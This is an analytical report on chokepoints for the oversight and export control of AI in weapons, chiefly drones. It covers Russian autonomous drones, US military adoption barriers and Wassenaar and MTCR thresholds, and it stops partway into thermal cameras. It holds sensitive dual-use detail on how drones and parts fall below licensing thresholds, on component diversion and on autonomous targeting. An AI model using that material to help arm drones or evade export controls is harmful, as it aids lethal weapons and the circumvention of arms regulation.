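# Chokepoints for the oversight and export control of AI built into weapons, vehicles and infrastructure

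## What AI in a physical system consists of, and what makes a chokepoint

Embedded AI runs on a computer inside the machine it controls and needs no link to a data centre. Drones, missiles, road vehicles and the control equipment of power grids can all carry it. Its most visible military use at present is in Ukraine. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies fly AI-powered drones, and that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

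A government that wants to monitor, deny or limit AI in weapons, vehicles and infrastructure can do little about the software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Physical parts and continuing services are easier to control. A chokepoint is a part, material, machine or service that a product needs and that few suppliers control, so that one of them or its government can monitor or stop the flow. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, uses the word more loosely, for any key technology or supply-chain node that someone can disrupt or exploit. The narrower definition is useful because it identifies someone who can act. Nearly all the candidates in a drone or a vehicle are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, which causes much of the difficulty in controlling them.

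### The layers of an AI-guided drone

A small drone is a convenient example because it has every layer and little else. Its motion sensors (accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers) measure movement and heading to keep the flight steady, while cameras, infrared imagers or radar capture the surroundings. The readings go to an onboard processor, often a graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out many calculations in parallel. Other processors can run the same algorithms, usually more slowly. The drone also needs separate memory chips, because a neural network has millions of parameters or more and the processor's own memory is too small to hold them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) treats sensors, processors and memory as the hardware that limits what a drone can do by itself.

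The trained model is a file of numbers in that memory. Given a camera image, it might return the position of a vehicle in the frame. A flight controller, usually a much simpler computer that hobby drones also have, turns the resulting instruction into speeds for the battery-powered motors. A radio or satellite link carries video to a human operator and commands back, and a satellite navigation receiver gives the drone its position. Engineers trained the model far away, in a data centre or on a workstation that the drone may never contact.

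The survey *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025) gives the onboard cycle in one line:

a(t) = F(s(t)), with τ < δ

Here s(t) stands for the sensor readings at time t, F for the onboard model, a(t) for the action that follows, τ for the time the computation takes, and δ for the longest delay the task allows. If δ is 100 milliseconds, for example, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost three metres in that time.

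Training a model means passing large amounts of data through a network and repeatedly adjusting its parameters until the outputs are good enough. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means applying the finished parameters to a new input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that needs the most computation, and notes that running a single copy of a finished model needs relatively little. Training sites for the largest models are hard to hide because they draw so much power. One cluster of 20,000 data-centre chips described in the paper would draw more than 25 megawatts.

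Controls on training compute are less effective for narrow models, which can need far less of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A network that only has to find vehicles in a camera image can be smaller still, and a single workstation can train one. US export controls on data-centre AI chips therefore restrict hardware that a drone maker may hardly use. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that specialised military AI is one case that probably needs another approach.

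### Why the computing moves on board

Jamming floods a radio frequency with noise so that a receiver cannot pick up the intended signal. A drone that relies on a remote server to process its video stops working properly when the link fails. Bondar concludes that battlefield jamming makes reliance on remote servers infeasible, so the model has to run inside the drone.

How much the AI does on board varies. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), in the Norwegian trade press, describes drones that people still fly by hand, with neural networks that recognise objects and steer the final stretch. Navigation has also moved on board because of jamming. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian attack drones can find their way using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on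 satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. A writer in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, defines true autonomy, the far end of the range, as onboard sensors and algorithms carrying out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists have recovered Russian drones with no modem or other external communication system. An enemy has no control signal to jam on such a drone, and a supplier has no connection through which to switch it off.

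Civilian engineers face a similar choice. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) compares three designs for groups of drones: one that stands alone, one that uses nearby computers, and one that also uses a distant cloud. The stand-alone design suits disaster zones, wilderness and hostile regions, but it can run only small or compressed models.

The limits on such a computer are size, weight and power. Each gram and each watt that it takes comes out of flight time or payload. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) includes a rough classification:

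| Class | Diameter | Weight | Total power | Computer on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50 cm | 1 kg or more | 100 W or more | desktop class |
| Micro | about 25 cm | about 0.5 kg | about 50 W | embedded computer |
| Nano | about 10 cm | about 10 g | about 5 W | microcontroller |
| Pico | about 2 cm | under 1 g | about 0.1 W | ultra-low-power chip |

The power column covers the whole vehicle, and the computer uses only a share of that power. In the smallest machines the share is tiny. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reviews drones under 50 grams whose onboard computing must run on less than a tenth of a watt. A data-centre server with eight AI chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to figures used by Sastry and colleagues. That is nearly 1,300 watts per chip, more than ten times the minimum for a whole drone in the standard class.

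The chips that governments watch most closely use too much power for small drones. These drones can instead carry a cheap, general-purpose computer of the kind also used in warehouse robots and inspection cameras, such as the Nvidia Jetson modules found in Russian drones.

### How export control works

Export control is the usual legal means of stopping a part. A control list is a legal list of goods that need a government licence to export, usually with technical thresholds. To get a licence, the exporter tells officials what the goods are, who will receive them and for what purpose, and the officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Goods below the thresholds normally don't need a licence.

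An end-use control closes part of that gap by requiring a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden use or user. A firm can sell ordinary electric motors to a toy maker without a licence, but it needs one for the same motors once it learns that the buyer supplies a missile plant.

Diversion is the transfer of lawfully sold goods to a prohibited buyer, usually through other countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, direct exports of chips and microelectronics to Russia from Western and allied countries fell sharply. Bondar writes that shipments from China and Hong Kong rose and that intermediary countries often provided another route.

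Some controls depend on a product's performance and others on its destination. Under a performance control, a camera needs a licence only if its sensitivity exceeds a set level. Under a destination control, even an ordinary component can need a licence for one country and ship freely to another. Many rules combine the two by applying a technical threshold only to certain countries.

Performance thresholds and destination controls fail in different ways. Officials can measure performance, and a threshold leaves ordinary trade alone, but a buyer may find that goods just below it are good enough. A drone that only needs to follow a shape in a camera image, for example, does not need much performance. Destination controls can reach goods of any quality, but they depend on what the exporter knows about the final buyer, and people who divert goods try to hide that buyer from the exporter.

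### What a chokepoint can be used for

A government may want to use a chokepoint to monitor who has what, to deny supply, or to restrict what a device can do after sale. These aims resemble the three capacities that Sastry and colleagues hope to gain from control over computing power, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Their use of "allocation" also includes steering chips towards beneficial projects.

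Monitoring requires records and somebody to keep them. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would not by itself prevent any sale. Denial is more demanding, since the supplier must be able to refuse the sale and the buyer must have no other source. Restriction after sale has two main forms. One is a hardware lock, a function built into a device that limits where, when or for whom it works. The other is a service that the device keeps needing and that the provider can withdraw.

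Oversight and export control can conflict. A buyer who expects refusal has a reason to build or find a supply chain outside the controlling government's reach. If it does, the government can no longer count those purchases. Sastry and colleagues raise this concern about US chip controls on China. They also warn that remote kill switches create security risks, because an attacker might gain control of them.

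### Five tests

Five tests help to tell a strong chokepoint from a weak one.

- Need: the product must fail, or work much worse, without the item. A bakery cannot open without flour, though it can manage without sesame seeds.
- Concentration of supply: few firms or countries must control the item. Amazon and Microsoft together take about 70 to 80 per cent of revenue in the British market for cloud infrastructure, according to Sim and colleagues, so a decision by either company reaches a large part of the country's economy.
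- Separability from civilian trade: officials must be able to tell military purchases from the rest, or stop them without stopping the rest. A fermenter fails badly here because, in the example that Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes from arms-control scholarship, it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.
- Control after sale: the supplier or its government must keep some hold on the item once it has left the warehouse. A hardware shop has no say over a hammer it sold yesterday, while a mobile network can refuse service to a stolen phone.
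- Time to substitute: the buyer must need long enough to find or build a replacement for the interruption to matter. A café that loses its milk supplier can have another by the next morning, but an airline that loses its engine maker may wait years.

Need, concentration and time to substitute resemble what Sim and colleagues measure as a country's exposure, but from the perspective of the government that controls the chokepoint. The other two tests matter because so much of the trade is civilian and because machines stay in use after they are sold. Some aims do not require passing all five tests. Denial can work without any control after sale if the buyer has no other source. A register of owners may be useful even where substitutes exist, as long as most buyers do not look for them.

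The time needed to substitute a component is easy to underestimate because the new part usually still has to be integrated. Integration means making AI work inside a weapon or force. It takes sensors, computers, software, testing, production, training and tactics, and changing a component can disturb several of these. Time to substitute also matters for the side imposing the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that in a major war with China, mass production of autonomous drones would require substitutes that do not yet exist for Chinese components, as well as changes to doctrine, training and logistics that there might not be time to make.

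### Enriched uranium and the small computer

Enriched uranium is the standard model of a good chokepoint. Miners dig up ore, mills process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to the low level used in power stations or the high level that can be used in weapons. A bomb programme needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states also control. Enrichment is slow, difficult and expensive. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of the material from mine to disposal and monitor breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough for one weapon.

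AI chips are often compared to uranium. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call uranium the linchpin of atomic power and give AI chips similar strategic importance. They want states to track shipments and inventories of high-end chips and to build location features into them. Sastry and colleagues liken training a model to enrichment, and point out that some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They admit that the likeness is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it.

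Both works focus on data-centre chips, and the comparison holds much less well for the small computer in a drone. Neither kind of chip is radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports can't detect them. But data-centre chips tend to end up in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies, which makes them easier to find than a computer inside a drone. The drone computer also has many civilian uses, and nothing measurable about it changes when it is moved from a crop sprayer to a weapon. Firms in several countries make suitable processors.

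Know-how is also a weaker barrier for AI than for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, because the material and skills are so hard to obtain. With AI, a person with moderate expertise can skip the expensive training by using published model weights, the parameters of a trained network.

A nuclear programme with half the material for a bomb has no bomb, which is why inspectors care about the cumulative total, but a drone maker with half the computers it ordered can still build half the drones. Partial denial may therefore reduce an army's stock of AI-guided weapons without ever bringing it to zero. The maker can also use the remaining airframes by fitting a slower processor, or by leaving out the AI and having a human pilot fly the drone for as long as the radio link holds.

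## Russian AI drones and the US drone programme: what it takes to turn AI into military effect

Russia is well behind the United States in advanced AI models, yet it has sent drones into combat that apparently select their own targets. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes this to heavy investment in narrow uses of machine learning. The US military has access to better models and chips but has far fewer cheap drones. Much of that gap comes from the work of integrating AI into weapons, so a government that wants to control another country's AI weapons needs to know how much of that work depends on things it can withhold.

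### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Russia may have used it as early as February 2025, and by mid-May it was flying 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front. The sortie count comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist who has since become a government adviser. Much of what outsiders know about the drone comes from him or from Ukrainian military intelligence.

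In a study published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Bondar concludes that the V2U is probably a fully autonomous weapon. Her evidence includes the wreckage of V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in 2025. Those from June and July had modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no means of communication, but they did have a commercial US-designed computer powerful enough for image recognition. She also cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together.

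The drones' behaviour in that attack is weaker evidence than the wreckage, because V2Us captured in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have ordered the change of plan. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found that a pilot could fly the early version manually, using its camera.

Accounts of the later V2U versions conflict. In Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov describes at least three V2Us without a modem, but in February 2026 he reported one with a Chinese mesh modem. Mesh modems relay signals from drone to drone, extending the group's range. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) describes the network as a way to control drones in real time.

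Both findings can be true if Russia builds several versions. A modem does not prove that a person selects the target, because the operator may only be watching the video. Russia has certainly not given up radio links. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range drones that use cameras and mesh networks for precise strikes on Kyiv. Whether a drone carries a modem matters to a government looking for chokepoints, because a modem has a seller and its signal can reveal the drone.

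### The Molniya, from garages to mass production

Volunteer civilian engineers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, outside the state design bureaus, as a substitute for more expensive attack drones. The first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. Bondar writes that the government then paid to expand production and that a company called Sudoplatov took over supervising it. The designers used simple materials and civilian electronics, partly because sanctions can't easily cover them.

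The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each. Versions with better cameras and a satellite link cost about $5,000, while the Lancet, an established Russian drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets.

At first, the Molniya's AI could only follow a target that an operator had marked on the screen and steer the drone over the final stretch, even if the radio link failed. It tracked contrast and movement without recognising the object. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version now has basic AI functions of this kind.

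By the summer of 2026 some Molniyas could reportedly select their own targets. On 6 July one of them crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told the New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

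Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code for recognising targets. Code is better evidence of autonomy than a missing modem, but this evidence reached the public through one side in the war. The published photographs show computers from two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed the model of computer in those photographs, but that does not show what software was on it.

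It is unclear how many Molniyas have the newer software. Kramer's sources describe Russian trials in Zaporizhzhia, while in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes use along the entire front. He says Ukraine was first to use AI to search for targets, but Russia expanded its use faster by putting it on its cheapest drone.

Kronshtadt, a better-connected Russian company that makes large long-range drones and depended heavily on state contracts, did much worse. It had promoted AI-coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that any had entered service, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Russia has also scaled down its ambitions for command software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a shift from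 a single comprehensive system towards separate programs for particular battlefield tasks.

### Russia's drone schools

Soldiers need training to use all this equipment. When the full-scale invasion began in 2022, the Russian army had no structured drone training, so volunteers provided it. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel that year with a few engineers and a course for operators. It now has centres in roughly 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine, and has trained thousands of people, typically for two to three months. Its engineers also develop equipment and can test it on the courses. In August 2025 Archangel agreed to help the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov choose independent developers' designs for larger-scale production.

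The defence ministry copied the model in August 2024, when it set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre, and brought in experienced pilots from existing volunteer formations. Rubicon's members fight, then travel along the front to open local schools and teach what worked. In 2025 the ministry officially established a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch may have its own academy by 2027.

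The state is also recruiting much younger people. The Voin Center, a youth organisation with more than 20 regional branches, teaches drone flying in its military courses for schoolchildren and students. Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025) reports that pupils sometimes earn extra exam points for taking part in drone projects, and that some build or test drones with military uses. It also reports that Russian drone output in 2024 was 2.5 times that of 2023.

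Bondar concludes that battlefield results depend on training, not just hardware. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes where Rubicon appeared, including better coordination and more attacks on antennas and satellite terminals. But Rubicon had gathered many of the best pilots into one unit while drone production was rising, so it's unclear from those reports how much the training contributed. Training is also uneven, with some contract soldiers receiving only three weeks in total before they go to the front.

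### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the obstacles to American military AI into eight groups and uses autonomous drones as the case study. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on his own service and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. He uses examples to explain how each obstacle works but does not try to measure how much delay each one causes.

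The first problems he lists are technical. The best object-detection models that can run on a small onboard computer perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. A drone on a battlefield also has to cope with smoke, decoys and wrecked vehicles.

Steckler takes his example of cultural inertia from his own experience. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with an ageing reconnaissance drone, the Shadow, which it treated as an accessory to the helicopter. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

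In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme called Replicator and promised several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Bureaucracy hampered the programme, which had no budget line of its own and had to work through the armed services' existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition.

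Politics can keep old equipment in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on a drone that is more resistant to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly refused.

Of the bottlenecks, the industrial one is most like a chokepoint. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds crewless ships, needs electronic motor components that only two or three suppliers in the world make. It also competes with data-centre builders for engines, because manufacturers such as Caterpillar use the same engines in backup generators. American drone makers pay far more for parts than Ukrainian or Russian makers do, because US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons.

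The Fire Scout, a crewless Navy helicopter, spent most of its short life in testing. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. Ukraine has cut approval of a new unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do this because the drones are cheap and units discard the ones that fail. Steckler would not copy this approach for complex weapons, and criticises the Pentagon for cutting the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent in 2025.

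Steckler uses "integration" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean fitting a finished system into a unit. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The units receiving Replicator's drones had no new doctrine for using them. A new Army course on small drones lasts only three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

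The last bottleneck is human oversight. Pilots of armed aircraft waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. As long as a commander has to approve each use of force, software can't shorten that wait much.

Steckler expects a major war to remove the political and bureaucratic obstacles quickly, but the industrial ones, such as the reliance on Chinese components, would last longer.

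### How much onboard guidance improves results

The main figure for Ukraine concerns navigation, which is broader than target tracking. Citing a March 2025 CSIS report, Steckler writes that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would reduce the number of drones an army must launch for each one that arrives from between six and seven to 1.3.

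The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone. If the drone itself costs $700, the module could cut the average cost of getting one drone to its target from about $4,700 to about $1,300.

These figures call for caution because Steckler doesn't give the sample size, type of drone or method of counting. He also says the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that arrives may still miss. A fair comparison would test the same drones with the software on and off, flown by equally skilled pilots under the same jamming. Pilot skill alone could distort the result, since one analyst Steckler quotes attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to it.

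Videos of successful strikes are a poor substitute for such a test. The maker of the Lancet has publicised a hit on a Ukrainian sea drone, and Russian reports say the weapon uses AI guidance in its final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, which suggests that the software helps pilots more than it replaces them. Steckler writes that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. This is true of most drones, although the Molniyas without antennas appear to be exceptions.

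If the CSIS figures are roughly right, an army that lost its onboard guidance would need about five times as many drones to get the same number to their targets. It would also look for other ways around jamming. Many pilots in Ukraine already control drones through fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam.

### Organisation against invention

Steckler's paper draws its theory from two political scientists. Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on money and on how much it must reorganise to use the technology at scale. Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain a transformative advantage by spreading a technology widely, not just by inventing it. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reaches a similar conclusion by studying one weapon, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now makes as the Geran. It says advantage depends more on the ability to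 keep improving a weapon after it enters combat than on the quality of the first design.

The Russian cases fit this view well. Russian developers adapt models that Western and Chinese companies have published. Amateurs developed the Molniya, which succeeded because the state could mass-produce it. Kronshtadt had more ambitious plans but achieved little. If Beskrestnov is right, Ukraine had the idea of AI target search first but still lost its lead.

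The comparison with the United States is weaker evidence. Russia has been fighting a large war for more than four years, with low wages and cheap Chinese parts, while the United States has faced no comparable pressure to change. Replicator's failure shows that money and advanced technology are not enough, but it doesn't rule out that a much bigger lead in AI would make a difference.

A serious counterargument is that advanced AI might do much of the integration itself. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours adapting new guidance software to each of many airframes, and a model that writes and tests code could take over much of that work. It could also produce simulated scenes for training, propose designs and plan production lines. A country ahead in AI would then get ahead in integration too, and export controls on data-centre chips would affect drones even though no drone contains such a chip.

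The best evidence from 2026 on turning AI into military effect comes from the office work of processing targets. Maven, the US military's targeting software, originally relied on computer vision. According to an official whom Steckler cites, this raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, the number of targets struck was limited mainly by aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets, rather than by processing.

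Simulation may be able to replace some battlefield data. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality.

The evidence on manufacturing is thinner. The fastest recent American success is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone made by SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Steckler credits a flexible procurement programme and a small specialised firm. The company also had an Iranian drone to copy. LUCAS shows that the United States can move quickly, but it is weak evidence on whether AI speeds up production.

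The case for AI-driven integration is already good for software and staff work but unproven for factories. Better design might reduce the number of scarce engines or batteries needed, but factories would still have to make some. As models improve, the delay will probably come less from software and more from production and people.

### What an outsider can see or stop

A foreign government can't affect most of the eight American bottlenecks. It can't impose a cautious military culture on another country or slow down that country's procurement offices. But it can worsen the industrial bottleneck, and the technical one too where a drone depends on an imported computer.

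| Step in integration | What an outsider may observe | What a supplier could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Buying parts | Orders, customs records, wreckage | Computers, cameras, modems, motors, batteries |
| Mass production | Factories, hiring, numbers of launches | Production machinery and materials |
| Field testing | Flights, crashes, radio signals | Little apart from the parts |
| Developing software | Little, unless captured code is readable | Little once a model is public or copied |
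| Training crews | Schools, recruitment, social media | Imported practice drones and spares |
| Tactics and doctrine | Manuals, changes seen in combat | Nothing |

Parts leave the clearest trace, sometimes well before a weapon appears. Beskrestnov recalls in Militarnyi that intelligence officers once told him Russia was negotiating with a Chinese factory for hundreds of thousands of mesh modems, a number he thought unrealistic. By February 2026 he was finding the modems on several types of Russian drone, so advance knowledge of the order had not stopped the delivery.

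Wreckage provides evidence after weapons have been used. By January 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had catalogued more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons. Russia's trials over Zaporizhzhia also left drones that had failed to explode, with their computers intact.

Software is much harder to control. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, describes AI guidance as cheap, compact, easy to move between platforms and independent of critical components. The claim about components may go too far, since investigators keep finding the same family of Nvidia computers in Russian drones. The software may also have a civilian origin. Bondar infers from an operator's interview that the Lancet's AI shares its basis with a program the manufacturer sells for monitoring energy infrastructure.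 An inspector who found that program in a civilian office would have no reason to suspect a weapon.

Some of the training is easy to observe, but it is very hard to block. Archangel advertises its work, and Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels for her study, some of them semi-closed. Foreign suppliers have nothing to withhold, because Rubicon's instructors carry their knowledge from one part of the front to the next. A parts embargo can still reduce training indirectly, because students crash drones and an army short of motors or computers has to decide how many to use for practice.

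## International control lists for drones and infrared cameras

A parts embargo needs a legal description of the parts it covers. For drones and thermal cameras, most Western exporters take that description from the control lists of two international bodies, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Neither was designed for cheap attack drones, and the lists' thresholds still suit larger aircraft better.

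### How the two regimes work

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods and has 42 member states. Its founding document was adopted in July 1996, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987, has 35 members and covers missiles, drones and the equipment for making them. Russia belongs to both, but China, the largest maker of small drones, belongs to neither.

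The members of each body agree on its control list by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Neither body has inspectors or a court. A US regulation describes MTCR membership as a voluntary pledge to follow common guidelines and restrict the listed goods. Each government writes the agreed entries into its own law, decides on licences and prosecutes its own exporters, so other members can object to a sale but cannot stop it.

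Changes to these lists can take a long time to reach national law. The EU combines the lists of several regimes in one annex, the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025). The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the annex published in the EU's official journal on 14 November 2025 reflects the Wassenaar list of December 2024 and the MTCR list of March 2024. Wassenaar published its next list three weeks later, on 5 December, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025).

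### The thresholds for drones

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts a complete drone in Category I, the stricter class, if it can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, says in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that there is a strong presumption that the government will refuse the sale of a Category I drone. Drones that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload fall into Category II, and officials judge each case separately.

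Category II also includes shorter-range drones with spraying equipment that holds more than 20 litres, if they can navigate autonomously or fly beyond the operator's direct vision. Many crop-spraying drones meet that description, as would a drone built to spread a chemical agent.

Under the MTCR, a drone's range is the distance it can fly one way with full tanks at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. The range of the radio link does not count, so a drone that loses contact with its operator after 50 kilometres can still be classed as having a range of 500. Officials must also consider whether the owner could trade range for payload. A drone advertised as carrying 400 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres might carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres if it took off with less fuel.

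Wassenaar's dual-use entry for drones, numbered 9A012 in the US and EU lists, depends on flying time instead. The current US version, in the Federal Register (2026), covers non-military drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight if they can fly for an hour or more. It also covers those that can fly for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of at least 46.3 kilometres an hour. The flying times assume still air at sea level.

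A typical FPV drone might fly for 15 minutes, travel 10 kilometres and carry two kilograms. According to the US Air Force, its Global Hawk surveillance drone can fly for more than 34 hours, travel about 22,800 kilometres and carry about 1,360 kilograms. The table compares both drones' performance with each control-list entry.

| Entry | Threshold | FPV drone | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I | 500 kg carried over 300 km | Not met | Met |
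| MTCR Category II, range | 300 km with a smaller payload | Not met | Already in Category I |
| MTCR Category II, spraying | More than 20 litres | Not met | Not met |
| 9A012, longer flights | 1 hour or more, beyond sight | Not met | Met |
| 9A012, shorter flights | 30 to 60 minutes, beyond sight, in strong gusts | Not met | Endurance too long |

The Global Hawk is a military aircraft, so in practice exporters would check the munitions lists before 9A012. Those lists cover drones specially designed or modified for military use, regardless of range, including FPV drones built as weapons at the factory. But a workshop can import a hobby frame, four motors and a camera, none of which is a weapon, and build an armed drone itself.

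Popular camera drones can fall just short of the limits. The Chinese manufacturer DJI advertises a flight time of 46 minutes and wind resistance of 12 metres a second (43.2 kilometres an hour) for its Mavic 3. On those figures, the drone is about three kilometres an hour below the wind threshold in the entry for shorter flights.

### Small payloads in large numbers

The MTCR's founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and they estimated that a simple warhead weighed 500 kilograms. Judging each vehicle separately suits that purpose, since one is enough to destroy a city. FPV drones do their damage in large numbers, and 250 of them carrying two kilograms each can deliver 500 kilograms while each stays far below every threshold. Better guidance makes payload an even poorer measure of the damage a drone can do, because a drone that hits a vehicle's weak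 point needs a smaller charge than an inaccurate weapon does.

Governments could lower the limits, but a threshold of ten minutes' flight would cover camera drones that people buy for weddings and roof inspections as well as most FPV drones. Licensing offices would have to process a huge civilian trade to find the few orders of concern. The present entry creates far less work. When BIS relaxed it in January 2026, the agency expected only 30 fewer licence applications a year.

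A lower threshold would also do little to limit domestic production. Export lists apply when goods cross a border, and Russia assembles the Molniya and the V2U itself. It imports components, but most of them are too ordinary for a performance threshold to cover.

The lists contain even less on autonomy. The MTCR's drone entries consider autonomous navigation only for sprayers, and they treat a sprayer that can navigate autonomously the same as one that can be flown by remote control beyond the operator's sight. In 9A012, the "operator" is anyone who initiates or commands the flight, so a soldier who launches a drone and walks away is its operator, as is a pilot who steers it all the way. Neither the MTCR entries nor 9A012 depends on whether a person or the software selects the target. An exporter could add target-selection software to a civilian drone without changing its endurance, range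 or payload, although an end-use control might then apply, as might the munitions list if the change was for military use.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. A technician can time a flight or weigh a payload, but target selection may depend on a software update installed after the sale. A test would also have to distinguish a camera that follows a cyclist from one that follows a soldier, even though the tracking may be identical.

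### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms a picture from the heat that objects give off, so a drone carrying one can find people and vehicles at night. The lists cover both the finished camera and the detector inside it, a flat array of tiny heat-sensitive elements that each supply one point of the picture. In the US and EU lists, detectors fall under entry 6A002 and cameras under 6A003.

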